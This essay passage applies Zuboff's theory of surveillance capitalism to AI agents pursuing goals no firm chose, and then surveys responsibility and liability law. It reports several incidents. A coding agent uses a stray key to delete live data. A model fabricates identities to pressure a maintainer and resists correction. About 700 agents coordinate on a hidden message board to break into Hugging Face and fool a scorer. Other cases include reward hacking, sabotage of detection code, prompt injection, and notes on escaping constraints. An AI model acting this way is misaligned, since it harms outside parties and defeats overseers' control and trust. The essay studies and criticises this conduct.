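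Later systems do adjust to people's reactions, and they appear to persuade better. El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions and asked which one would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, where chance would give half. The test measured stated preferences, not purchases. In larger experiments reported by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. The contagion study tested a different kind of system, so it is not a good reason to dismiss the influence of today's chatbots.

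Doctorow and Hafermalz mainly dispute that firms have control, meaning the ability to get a chosen person to do a chosen thing. The by-product Russell describes and OpenAI's flattering chatbot require only influence, which can push people in a direction nobody chose. Weak control is not reassuring in these cases, because a firm that cannot aim its influence may also be unable to stop it quickly. But Zuboff's puppet master metaphor does overstate such a firm's control.

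The boasts that Zuboff collected are poor evidence that the apparatus works, but they support the other half of her definition, instrumentalization, more than her critics allow. They are good evidence of how the people who build and sell the apparatus regard everyone else. One man counts it as a result when five percent of people act against their own inclination, and he grants that they lose some self-control. His statement describes instrumentalization exactly, whether or not the five percent figure is true. The dispute over persuasion would matter less for an AI agent that got its way by operating computer systems directly, because it would not need to change anyone's mind.

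## AI agents with goals that no firm chose

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this by operating computers, without having to persuade anyone, and no one at OpenAI had told them to do it. They seem to have had a goal that no firm chose, but that phrase covers at least four situations. An agent may pursue an assigned goal by means that the people who assigned it would never have approved. Its training may have given it a different aim from the one its developers intended. A user or an intruder may have supplied the aim. Many agents may together produce a result that none of them sought.

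### Means that nobody approved

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. The agent was trying to fix a problem in work the company had given it, so only its method was something no firm had chosen.

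A second incident that year is harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. When its first attempts failed, the model invented fake identities to pressure a real person who maintained a software project into accepting malware. The Associated Press, in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), reported Anthropic's finding that the model, having started on this attack, could hardly be made to give it up, although the company had told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says that its newer models are less likely to act this way.

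The institute chose the aim of retrieving the data, and Mythos 5 appears to have pursued it throughout. But when someone sets a task and then rules out one way of doing it, they change the task. An agent that keeps using the forbidden method is pursuing the earlier version, which nobody wants any longer. The agent would be further from the chosen goal if it went on deceiving people after it had the data. A useful test is therefore whether an agent drops a tactic once it stops serving the task.

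Sometimes a firm leaves the choice of task to the agent. The same Associated Press timeline describes how Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The false tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. No one at Anthropic chose to send it, although someone there had decided to let the model choose what to do on strangers' websites.

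### Aims that training produced

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward only approximates what the developers want. An agent that earns it in a way they did not intend is *reward hacking*. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

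*Goal misgeneralization* can happen even when the reward is right. The agent learns to pursue something that coincided with the reward in training, and keeps pursuing it when it no longer leads to the reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it because it had learned to go to the end of the level instead.

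In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested how learning to cheat affects a language model's behavior in situations its training had not covered. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. When they then asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of trials.

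In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but its bad behavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers had supplied the cheats and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the study shows how an unwanted aim can arise and spread, but not how often this happens. Nobody asked for a model that sabotages safety research, but the outcome still depended heavily on the people who did the training, since a change in their instructions removed most of the bad behavior elsewhere.

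### Aims from outside and results that nobody sought

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organizations, a few of them successfully. The company estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic had not chosen the aim, but the agent still carried out the plans of the people using it, much as technology does in Zuboff's theory.

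An intruder can also take over someone else's agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an email the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It may be hard to tell afterwards whether an aim came from an intruder or from training. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. Although the scripts look like something an intruder would plant, OpenAI believes the behavior "might be rooted" in its efforts to train models to resist prompt injection, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, but says it is uncertain.

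In the last of the four situations, agents caused something that none of them had sought. On July 4, a few days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so many OpenAI agents were using one of the company's internal services that it stopped working. Security staff investigated and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages the agents had been leaving for one another. The outage set back what many of the agents were doing.

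An outage like this resembles a traffic jam, which drivers cause together although each wants to get home. Nothing steers toward a traffic jam or restores it once it clears, so it is not a goal in any useful sense. In List and Pettit's puzzle, by contrast, a company's board adopts a policy that every director opposes, and its staff then work to carry it out. Results like the outage can still do great harm. Stuart Russell told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November that losses of control had so far occurred "in cyberspace" but could easily occur in financial markets.

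### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a specified software flaw to obtain a hidden string, the "flag", which proves that it got in. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. About 95 percent of the agents that took part in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

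The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had improvised a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. At first many of the agents asked one another for help with their exercises, but soon most of the traffic concerned ways to get a passing score by deception.

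The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. By the afternoon of July 11, roughly 700 agents were taking part. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in. The agents obtained some private data and gained wide access to Hugging Face's systems before the company shut them out on July 13.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had not been solved by any of its models before July, and that these made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

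### What the agents were after

METR found that most of the agents already had the answers, because they had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Their main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. These findings change both parts of Fortune's (2026) earlier account, published in July, that the models were looking for answers among Hugging Face's datasets and may not even have considered what they did cheating.

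OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, and OpenAI writes that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score". OpenAI puts more weight than METR on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but it agrees that guesses about the scoring kept many agents going for days.

Saying that a model "concluded" or "believed" something is shorthand here. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators compared about 1,300 records of that reasoning with what the agents did. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then joined it. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and went on, "Yet goal solution." A few refused. One of them wrote, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical.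 We won't." RCE is hackers' abbreviation for running one's own code on someone else's machine.

Most of the agents shared the aim of getting a passing score. OpenAI had not given them this aim, since it had set the exercises and told them to use only the specified flaw. The company gives some evidence that the aim came from training. In a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to cheat by probing hidden files and systems became more frequent. Training then reinforced these attempts, which OpenAI says may have made the model more inclined to do the same in July.

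Some of the agents also seem to have pursued something other than their exercise or their own score. One wrote that its task had been an exploit challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but give the other agents useful information. This is the best evidence in this case for a goal that nobody set, because the agents kept doing this when it no longer served their task, which is the test suggested above.

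But the sacrifice was often small. The agents that recruited volunteers looked for others with little of their working budget left, and told some that their scores were already lost. OpenAI also trains its models to work together in some settings, and one of its researchers suggested to METR that this could explain why the agents were ready to help. So helping the group may be a habit from training that carried over to a setting where it didn't belong.

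Agents also gave each other instructions. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and stopped. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The first agent's aim came from outside, much as it would have from an intruder, but the source was another copy of an OpenAI model. A single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

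METR had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behavior arose in training, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of participants and messages are more reliable than their findings about any particular agent's motives.

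OpenAI later built a test of how often its models attack computer systems while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product. So whether the agents acted on their aims, whatever those were, depended heavily on conditions that people at OpenAI had set.

### Whether "rogue" shields the firms

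People who read the same reports disagreed sharply about them. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two extremes, with some seeing the incident as an early outbreak of "autonomous machine civilization" and others as an ordinary security failure with a badly isolated test and an irresponsible setup. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* sides with the skeptics and cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark blaming "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" as an example of the hype.

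Skeptics held this suspicion before the incident. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who fear an all-powerful AI and people who promise one both exaggerate the technology and draw attention away from the people it is harming now. Their argument extends Zuboff's criticism of inevitabilism to those who dread the future that the industry advertises.

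El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the connection to Zuboff explicit. He argues that the fear of a murderous superintelligence works mainly as an "ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism and from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. He says this fear leads the public to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of avoiding a future catastrophe. He also finds that the technical failures of current models are ordinary engineering problems, and that standard techniques have reduced the rate of catastrophic failures year after year.

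El Louadi finished his paper in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026. They do not refute his main claim, since nobody has observed a superintelligence and the break-in killed no one. He sorts the dangers into observable ones, such as lost jobs and biased systems, which he thinks people can deal with, and speculative ones, such as a superintelligence with the wrong aims. But the attack by seven hundred agents on a company that had nothing to do with their assignment fits neither group, because it was observable and was also a smaller version of what he had called speculative.

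Cory Doctorow puts the objection in terms of who gains and who gets the blame. In June 2026, before the break-in, he told Democracy Now! that science fiction is really about "who the gadget does things for and who the gadget does things to". His example was a hospital that replaces nine of its ten radiologists with a chatbot and keeps the last one to approve its findings and take the blame when a patient dies. He called this person an "accountability sink", a term from the writer Dan Davies. Doctorow has not changed his mind since July. *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) reports that at Harvard on September 30 he warned that talk of AI changing the world "for good or for ill" may miss the real risks.

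The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* applies Davies's term to the AI itself, because speculation about what such a system might decide distracts from what the companies building it are choosing now. Blaming a machine for a person's decision is what Rubel, Castro and Pham call agency laundering, and it reverses Doctorow's hospital example, in which a person takes the blame for a machine's mistake.

Others think the skeptics are ignoring conduct that is on record, whatever one thinks of the firms. In a piece on "AI denialism", the technology newsletter Platformer cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. One of the three people who investigated the break-in, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" and adds that it "might be the last one we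 get".

Much of the disagreement concerns the word "goal". Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, compares agents to macros, the recorded sequences of commands used in Word and Excel, and finds that regulating agents raises problems he has already seen with bank software. The comparison helps clarify who should have been supervising whom. But an ordinary macro repeats its steps and stops when something goes wrong, whereas the agents in the ExploitGym test kept trying new approaches for days as they met one obstacle after another. If having a goal requires persistence but not consciousness, these agents had one.

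The economist John Quiggin accepts this but still blames the firms. In *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (Crooked Timber, 2026), he discusses a security breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, that news reports attributed to an AI agent. He recalls that companies in the 1960s excused their failures by saying that the computer had made a mistake, and he thinks talk of "rogue agents" now serves the same purpose. He also says that the point of giving a program a task is to have it "get around obstacles", so it will treat its maker's restrictions as obstacles too. By this argument, firms that sell agents for their persistence cannot claim to be surprised when the agents get around those restrictions.

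The word "rogue" deserves some of the criticism because, as in "rogue employee", it implies that one actor broke the rules of an otherwise sound business, and OpenAI's other arrangements were not sound. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what this meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. It also had not applied its system for monitoring models' reasoning to these tests. By its own estimate, the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reasonably calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but still treats the incidents as serious.

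OpenAI's own account protects the company less than the skeptics expect. It refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed" and calls the incident a warning "for us and for the world", which spreads the responsibility rather widely. But most of the facts that count against OpenAI come from OpenAI. An organization that launders its agency hides its part in what happened, and OpenAI describes a good deal of its part in this report. The company's later record is worse. In October it disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated "critical". Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company neither discovered nor disclosed them until months later. The delay matters because nobody can question a firm about conduct it has not noticed or made public.

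OpenAI may be responsible for the attack even if no person directed it. Skeptics who deny that the agents had aims of their own weaken the case against the company, because if the agents had only done as they were told, the fault would lie in one careless instruction. The evidence instead points to months of decisions about what to reward, what to monitor and when to restart the tests, made by people who are easy to identify.

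The table uses "nobody" under benefit where no person or firm gained from the harm itself.

| Case | Origination | Direction | Benefit | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | PocketOS set the task | PocketOS set the aim, but no one approved the deletion | Nobody | PocketOS and the firms that supplied the agent |
| Mythos 5 and the maintainer | UK AI Security Institute set the task; Anthropic trained the model | The institute set the aim, but the model resisted correction | Nobody | Anthropic and the institute |
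| Model that learned to sabotage | Anthropic's researchers chose the training | No person set the sabotage as an aim | Nobody, though the researchers learned from it | Anthropic |
| Attacks with Claude Code | The attackers | The attackers | The attackers | The attackers, if anyone can reach them; Anthropic for access to its agent |
| Scripts to copy email | Uncertain, perhaps OpenAI's training | No known person | Nobody, since the scripts never ran | OpenAI |
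| Outage on July 4 | OpenAI launched the agents | Nobody | Nobody | OpenAI |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's training and test conditions | No person, though agents gave one another assignments | Nobody, and the scores did not improve | OpenAI |

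## The case that the firm is still the author

Every incident in that table began with an organization's decision, although in several of them nobody set the aim that led to the damage. The best case for extending Zuboff's theory to AI agents is that even when a firm did not choose an agent's goals, it is still their author, because people there chose to make and run the agent when they could not be sure of its goals.

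### What Zuboff says about AI

Since ChatGPT appeared, Zuboff has treated AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism. In a January 2023 interview with The Irish Times, *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie*, she said that ChatGPT had shocked people into seeing how far AI had come "with virtually no law and democratic governance". She argued that companies had used stolen human data to develop it, and repeated that she objected to the economic logic, not the technology. At a Harvard forum in September 2024, she compared the early taking of personal data with the use of books, newspapers, music and artists' voices to train AI systems. According to Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* (2024), she called this stealing and said that stealing "is a crime". In December 2025 she told *El País* that AI was surveillance capitalism with new methods, "still based on theft".

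In her July 2026 column, she accused governments of repeating the mistake of the early internet. According to HuffPost's summary, she thinks generative AI opened a second phase of the taking, in which companies collect texts, voices, faces and copyrighted works on a larger scale. The difference, in her account, is that the new tools produce information as well as predict behavior, and so affect what people can know.

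The charge of theft concerns how firms build their systems much more than what the systems do afterwards. It also fits Zuboff's older concepts awkwardly. Behavioral surplus is data beyond what a firm needs to improve its service, whereas a novel used to train a chatbot goes straight into the service. In both cases, though, a company takes something without asking. The taking is less clearly a crime than she suggests. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that its library of pirated copies was not.

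Zuboff's remarks about ownership matter more for authorship. She told the Harvard audience that AI would never serve the public while "this oligopoly owns and operates the entire market structure". On this view, a firm that owns the models, the computers and the route to customers authors what AI does to people, regardless of how any single system behaves.

Zuboff's vocabulary has also changed. Her 2019 book firmly separated instrumentarian power from totalitarianism and included tables contrasting them, as Alexander notes in *Reading the Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The headline of her 2026 column, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, includes the phrase "totalitarians-for-profit". An editor may have written the headline, but HuffPost reports "totalitarianism for profit" as her own accusation.

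A likely reason is that she had come to see the firms and the American government as partners. In *Notes from the New Frontier of Power*, written after the 2024 presidential election, Zuboff describes a "fusion scenario" in which the companies use their information power to serve the state, and the state lets them keep taking people's data. She had rejected the word "totalitarian" partly because she thought the companies had no political project. If they now serve one, that reason is weaker. Her other reason, that the word hinders resistance, also counts against the new phrase.

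The phrase at least names people, as does the summary under the column's headline. That summary blames "a group of corporate power brokers" for the collapse of democracy and compares abolishing their business practices to abolishing child labor and slavery.

Zuboff does not seem to have written about agents that escape their makers' direction. Her next book might take up the question. Profile Books lists it, still untitled, for March 18, 2027, with a description that concerns surveillance capitalism and democracy and does not mention AI. The argument that follows is therefore one a supporter of her theory could make, though she has not made it herself.

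### From the firm's choices to the agent's conduct

Firms choose to build agents, train them, connect them to other systems and release them, and they do so for gain. Whoever starts a process that they know they cannot direct is answerable for its results. So firms are answerable for what their agents do, including things nobody told the agents to do.

Zuboff gives a reason to insist that the firm is still the author. Zuboff (2019) writes that capitalism conceals itself in "the Trojan horse of technology" so that people will mistake its excesses for the inevitable result of how machines work. An agent with an aim of its own conceals the firm's role better than a search engine did, because the agent really has done something its owner did not order.

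Hugging Face first attributed a break-in on its systems to an AI agent, but the agent was run by a company where somebody had decided to relax a safeguard. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026, it said "an autonomous AI agent system" had driven it from end to end. A few days later, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack and that it had been running them with reduced refusals for an evaluation.

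Some firms also choose autonomy as a goal. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao points out that OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. She draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology replaces workers because people at the top choose to design it that way. A company that sets out to build systems that need little direction can't easily disclaim responsibility when they act without any.

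The customer makes some of these choices, though. A model's developer seldom decides which passwords, accounts and databases an agent can reach. The PocketOS agent, for instance, used an access key that someone had left in a file.

It is harder to see what a firm gains from a break-in that did not improve any test score. But a courier company that pays its drivers by the parcel profits from speed and loses money on every crash, and the crashes still result from the way it makes its profit. OpenAI likewise expects to earn money from capable agents, even if it loses money on some of what they do. Gain also matters less than the argument suggests. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, was not trying to make money when it set Mythos 5 a hacking task, and it had just as much duty to supervise the test. The profit motive helps explain why firms keep running agents they cannot fully direct,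 and it is a good reason to make them pay for the damage, but they would be answerable without it.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about starting a process that one cannot direct, and that claim is too broad as stated. Parents know they will not be able to direct their children's adult lives, yet we do not hold them to account for a robbery their son commits at forty, because he can answer for it himself. An AI agent cannot pay compensation, go to prison or owe its victim an apology. The claim holds up better if it covers only processes in which nobody later in the process can answer for the outcome in place of the person who started it.

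### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the standard objection to this claim in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because we assume they can predict and control its behavior. When an ordinary machine fails, we blame the manufacturer if the operator followed the manual, and the operator if not. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that holding either of them responsible would be unjust. Society would have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

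His argument moves too fast from not knowing the result to not being responsible for it. Someone who rolls boulders down a hill toward a campsite cannot predict which tent they will hit or steer them once they are moving, and we blame him for rolling them anyway. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason, and a reckless person usually does not know which harm will follow.

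Matthias could answer that everyone knows what a boulder can do, while the makers of a learning machine may not know even what kind of thing could go wrong. This is a fair reply for some systems, but whether it helps a given firm depends on what people there knew at the time. By 2026 Anthropic's sabotage experiments had shown developers that training can give a model aims nobody wanted, even if they could not predict which aims. OpenAI knew more, because one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board weeks before the attack.

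Whether the company had a good reason to take the risk is a separate question. The public has an interest in OpenAI finding out what its models can do, which is a reason to run the tests but does not explain why the company ran them without its monitoring system.

A charge of recklessness depends on what someone knew, so it fails where a company was honestly ignorant. Strict liability can apply in such cases because it makes people pay for certain harms even if they took every care. In the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a mill owner had a reservoir built in the 1860s, and the water broke through into old mine workings and flooded a neighbor's colliery. The owner had not known about the workings, but the courts made him pay because someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable if it does. The case appeals to people who worry about AI agents escaping.

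Strict liability determines who pays without showing that anyone deserves blame, so a victim could receive compensation even if Matthias is right about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes culpability from other kinds of responsibility, including the duty to explain one's conduct to those it affects and the duty to prevent future harm. Unpredictable machines threaten culpability most directly. A company that could not have foreseen an agent's act can still explain how it trained the agent, what access it granted and what it has changed since. To be answerable, the company needs only to be able to explain these things and to have the power to make the changes.

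### Many hands and unknown operators

Matthias assumes a manufacturer and an operator, but an AI agent usually has more people behind it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. She also noted that people readily blame the computer, and recommended strict liability for faulty consumer software.

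The PocketOS deletion involved the company that trained the model, the company that built a coding agent on it, whoever left the key in the file, and whoever gave that key permission to delete live data. Each could truthfully say that the deletion would not have happened if one of the others had been more careful.

Within a single company this problem is manageable. If a firm can be an agent in its own right, as List and Pettit argue, a victim can demand an account from the firm without first finding out which engineer made the mistake. Among several companies it is much harder, because each may have acted reasonably by its own standards and none of them saw the whole. Courts often let the victim recover all the damages from any one of the responsible companies, which must then get the others to contribute. This protects the victim, but the company that pays first may have done the least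 to cause the harm. "The firm" in the argument may therefore be several firms with unequal shares of responsibility.

Agents built on open-weight models stretch the argument further. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it without the developer's knowledge. Suppose a stranger removes the safeguards, gives the model a rented server and a little money, tells it to earn more, and loses interest. Months later the agent is breaking into other people's servers to keep itself running. The developer knew when it released the model that it could never direct or recall it. Read literally, the claim about processes that one cannot direct makes the developer answerable for the break-ins.

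By the same reading, a chemistry textbook's author would be answerable for a bomb that a reader built. The amended version avoids this, because the reader can answer for the bomb himself, just as the stranger who set up the agent can answer for what it did. If nobody can find the stranger, the developer is the only party left to sue. That may be a good practical reason to make the developer contribute to a compensation fund, but it does not mean that the developer did what the stranger did. How much the developer should answer for depends on what it had reason to expect when it published the model and how easily it could have reduced the danger beforehand, since it cannot do anything about the copies afterwards.

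### What courts and legislatures have decided

Courts and legislatures have begun to reject the defense that the machine acted by itself. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the journey, so the airline refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024 called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

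Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal. The chatbot had only given a wrong answer, which the airline could have discovered by testing it, so the case could be decided without a theory of unchosen goals. The defense is still interesting because a large company seriously argued that a program on its own website should be responsible for its own actions.

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars this kind of defense. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so developers and users can still blame one another. Matthias's argument therefore survives in a weaker form, because a company can still try to show that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would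 do.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closer to *Rylands*. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when they decide whether it was defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. The rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

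The directive has gaps where agents have done damage so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damaged property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. PocketOS and Hugging Face could not have used it because they are companies. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defense. A goal that no one chose and no existing test could detect might well count as such a defect.

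Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it in the course of business, which would often protect whoever published the model in the example of the stranger's server. But a supplier who takes personal data in return, and uses it for more than security, compatibility or interoperability, is acting in the course of business. The drafters came close to Zuboff's distinction between data that serves the user and data that serves the firm, and attached liability to the second use.

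Zuboff wants to hold people inside the firms responsible. Her July column praises the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, whose proposals include criminal liability for executives over illegal content on their platforms. According to HuffPost, she does not want states to take over the companies' power, and proposes democratic institutions that would protect citizens from both. Criminal liability would assign responsibility to a named person rather than to "the firm". It would also be the hardest kind of liability to apply to a goal that nobody chose, because serious crimes generally require knowledge or recklessness, and in a large company the people who notice a danger are often not the people in charge.

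Legislators can also ask a company to explain itself, which a court need not do to award damages. OpenAI faced such questioning at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026. A hearing does not compensate anyone, but questioning by elected officials is close to what Zuboff means when she asks "who decides who decides?"

### Agents that platforms run

The case that the firm is still the author is strongest when the firm keeps running the agent after selling it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect this to be the normal arrangement. A platform is a company, such as Amazon, that stands between people and the products, services or other people they want to reach, and takes something from each exchange. A *platform agent* is an AI agent that such a company controls and designs to serve its own interests. Kapoor and colleagues think that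 one general assistant will eventually do most of what people now do for themselves online.

They expect such an agent to increase the platform's power over its users. Targeted advertising works on averages, and they concede that it usually does little harm to any one person. An agent that handles someone's mail, purchases and appointments would know her "like a close friend", and the company could use that knowledge against her interests. It could have the agent choose the company's own products, and a user who no longer compares prices herself would be unlikely to notice. She would also find it hard to leave, since a new agent would lack the years of learning the old one had. Because the agent acts for her online, the company could stop her from doing something simply by making the agent refuse.

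These predictions are based on incentives, because there were no such universal assistants to study in 2025. The large platforms already have the users and the data, have spent billions on AI, and fear that a rival's agent will come between them and their customers. Radsch (2026) gives a similar diagnosis in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman on an assistant that would record "every conversation you've ever had in your life". Larry Page had predicted much the same in 2001.

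This argument supports Zuboff's claim well for agents that do what the platform wants. It supports it less well for agents that don't, because Kapoor and colleagues assume that the companies, and ultimately their chief executives, will keep control. An agent that escaped their control would fail to serve the platform too.

The same agent can follow its firm's design and also act in ways nobody wanted. Suppose a traveler asks a platform's agent for a cheap hotel. The agent shows her only hotels that pay the platform a commission, because the platform designed it to. Then, though nobody wanted this, it opens accounts in her name at a dozen booking sites and keeps collecting discounts after she returns home. The platform directed the choice of hotels, as Zuboff's theory would predict. It did not direct the agent to open the accounts, but it decided that the agent could act in her name, how long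 it could run and whether anyone would check what it did. OpenAI's later tests of its models showed that such decisions have a large effect.

Kapoor and colleagues do not regard platform agents as inevitable. They propose "agent advocates" that would serve only the user, run on her own hardware or in a private cloud, and use models that no platform owns. These would weaken the oligopoly that Zuboff blames, but there would also be more agents that no company can watch or switch off. If one went wrong, the user would be the person who had started it. Kapoor and colleagues also ask for common safety standards, but if their proposal succeeds, fewer of the harms agents cause will be traceable to a firm.

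### How much authorship this leaves the firm

The argument establishes origination for any firm that trained or deployed the agent, because nothing the agent does later changes the fact that people there decided to make it or put it to work. Several firms may share origination, though, and the developer of an open-weight model has a smaller part in what strangers do with it.

Treating the firm as the author keeps it answerable as long as the firm can stop the agent, retrain it or cut off its access, and someone outside can make the firm explain itself. AB 316 and the European directive strengthen outsiders' ability to get that explanation, but the firm can still lose control of the agent. If a copy is running on a computer the firm can't reach, the firm can explain where the agent came from and change how it makes the next one, but it can't change what that copy does.

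The argument does not show that the firm directs the agent. A firm sets the conditions under which an agent works, and careful conditions prevent a great deal, but Zuboff's image of the puppet master requires the firm to set the agent's aim as well. The firm can be answerable for what the agent does without having directed it, just as a person who leaves a gate open at night is answerable for the cattle on the road without having driven them there.

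The firm benefits from the business as a whole, but not necessarily from everything its agents do. It profits from selling agents that work for hours without supervision, and the same lack of supervision lets some of them pursue aims that don't benefit the firm.

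## Agents whose goals benefit nobody

A firm may gain nothing from an agent that has escaped its control, yet Zuboff describes a power that always serves someone. In her 2019 article, Zuboff writes that Big Other carries people along "to the fulfilment of others' ends", and she calls digital connection "a brazen means to others' commercial ends". Her wording leaves the theory open to a short objection:

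1. Instrumentarian power carries people toward others' ends.
2. An agent's unchosen goal is no person's end.
3. So the power that an agent has over people when it pursues such a goal is not instrumentarian.

The conclusion follows if "others" means people and the organizations they form. The claim about unchosen goals is true by definition. Zuboff therefore has to show that someone's ends are involved, stop requiring that the power serve someone, or accept that her theory does not cover these agents.

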